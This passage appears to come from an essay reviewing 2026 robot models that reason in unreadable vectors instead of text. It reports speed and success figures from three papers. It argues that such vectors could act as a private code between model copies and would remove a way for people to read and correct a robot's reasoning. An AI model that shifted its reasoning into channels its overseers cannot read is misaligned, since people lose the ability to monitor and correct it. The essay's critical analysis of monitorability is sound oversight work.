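Other robot models in 2026 drop the words at run time and reason in vectors, which are much faster to produce. *Latent Reasoning VLA* (Bai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) first trains a model to write its reasoning, then gradually replaces the words with vectors. On a simulated benchmark, the model succeeded 55.2% of the time without reasoning, 58.3% with text and 64.6% with vectors in place of the text. Adding vectors that predict the next image raised this to 68.8%. Each version had only 96 trials, so the model succeeded just six more times with the replacement vectors than with text.

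Their model takes 135 milliseconds per decision, compared with 4,434 for ECoT. ECoT is also larger and produces actions differently, so the missing text doesn't account for the whole difference.

*Think Less, Act Early* (2026) compares reasoning in vectors with reasoning in text at nearly the same delay, about 144 milliseconds. The policy that reasoned in vectors succeeded 98.3% of the time, and the one that reasoned in text succeeded 78.8% of the time. A policy with no reasoning reached 91.2% in 92 milliseconds. But the text policy had to cut its reasoning short to meet the time limit, so a policy trained to write one short instruction would be a fairer test of readable language.

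The model in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (Wu, Matsushima and Ota, 2026) produces up to two thought vectors, which it never turns into words, and uses them to plan a sequence of movements. During training, a second copy of the model, whose weights are a running average of the first copy's, also has to predict the right movements from the same vectors.

On a simulated benchmark with altered tasks, this raised average success to 64.0%, from 58.0% for π0.5. When objects were in new positions, success rose from 26.8% to 39.3%. The paper also reports gains in subtask success of 40.4% and 26.3% on two real robots. The main comparisons don't include a version of the same model that reasons in text, so they don't show that vectors work better than words.

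Wu and colleagues call the thoughts shareable and verifiable, and they test this by checking whether another copy of the model can use them. A private code between an instructor and an executor would also pass that test. The agent uses the thoughts to choose its actions, but a person can't read them.

Results like these put pressure on builders to give up readable channels, especially if they judge a robot only by its success rate and speed. Giving up those channels would also remove a way to correct the robot. In a test by Zawalski and colleagues, a person could interrupt ECoT once per attempt with a comment such as "release the mushroom now!", and ChatGPT rewrote the robot's reasoning to match. This raised success by 48% on the hardest tasks. A robot that reasons in vectors has no text to rewrite, and *Think Less, Act Early* had to train probes to find out what its robot's vectors contained.
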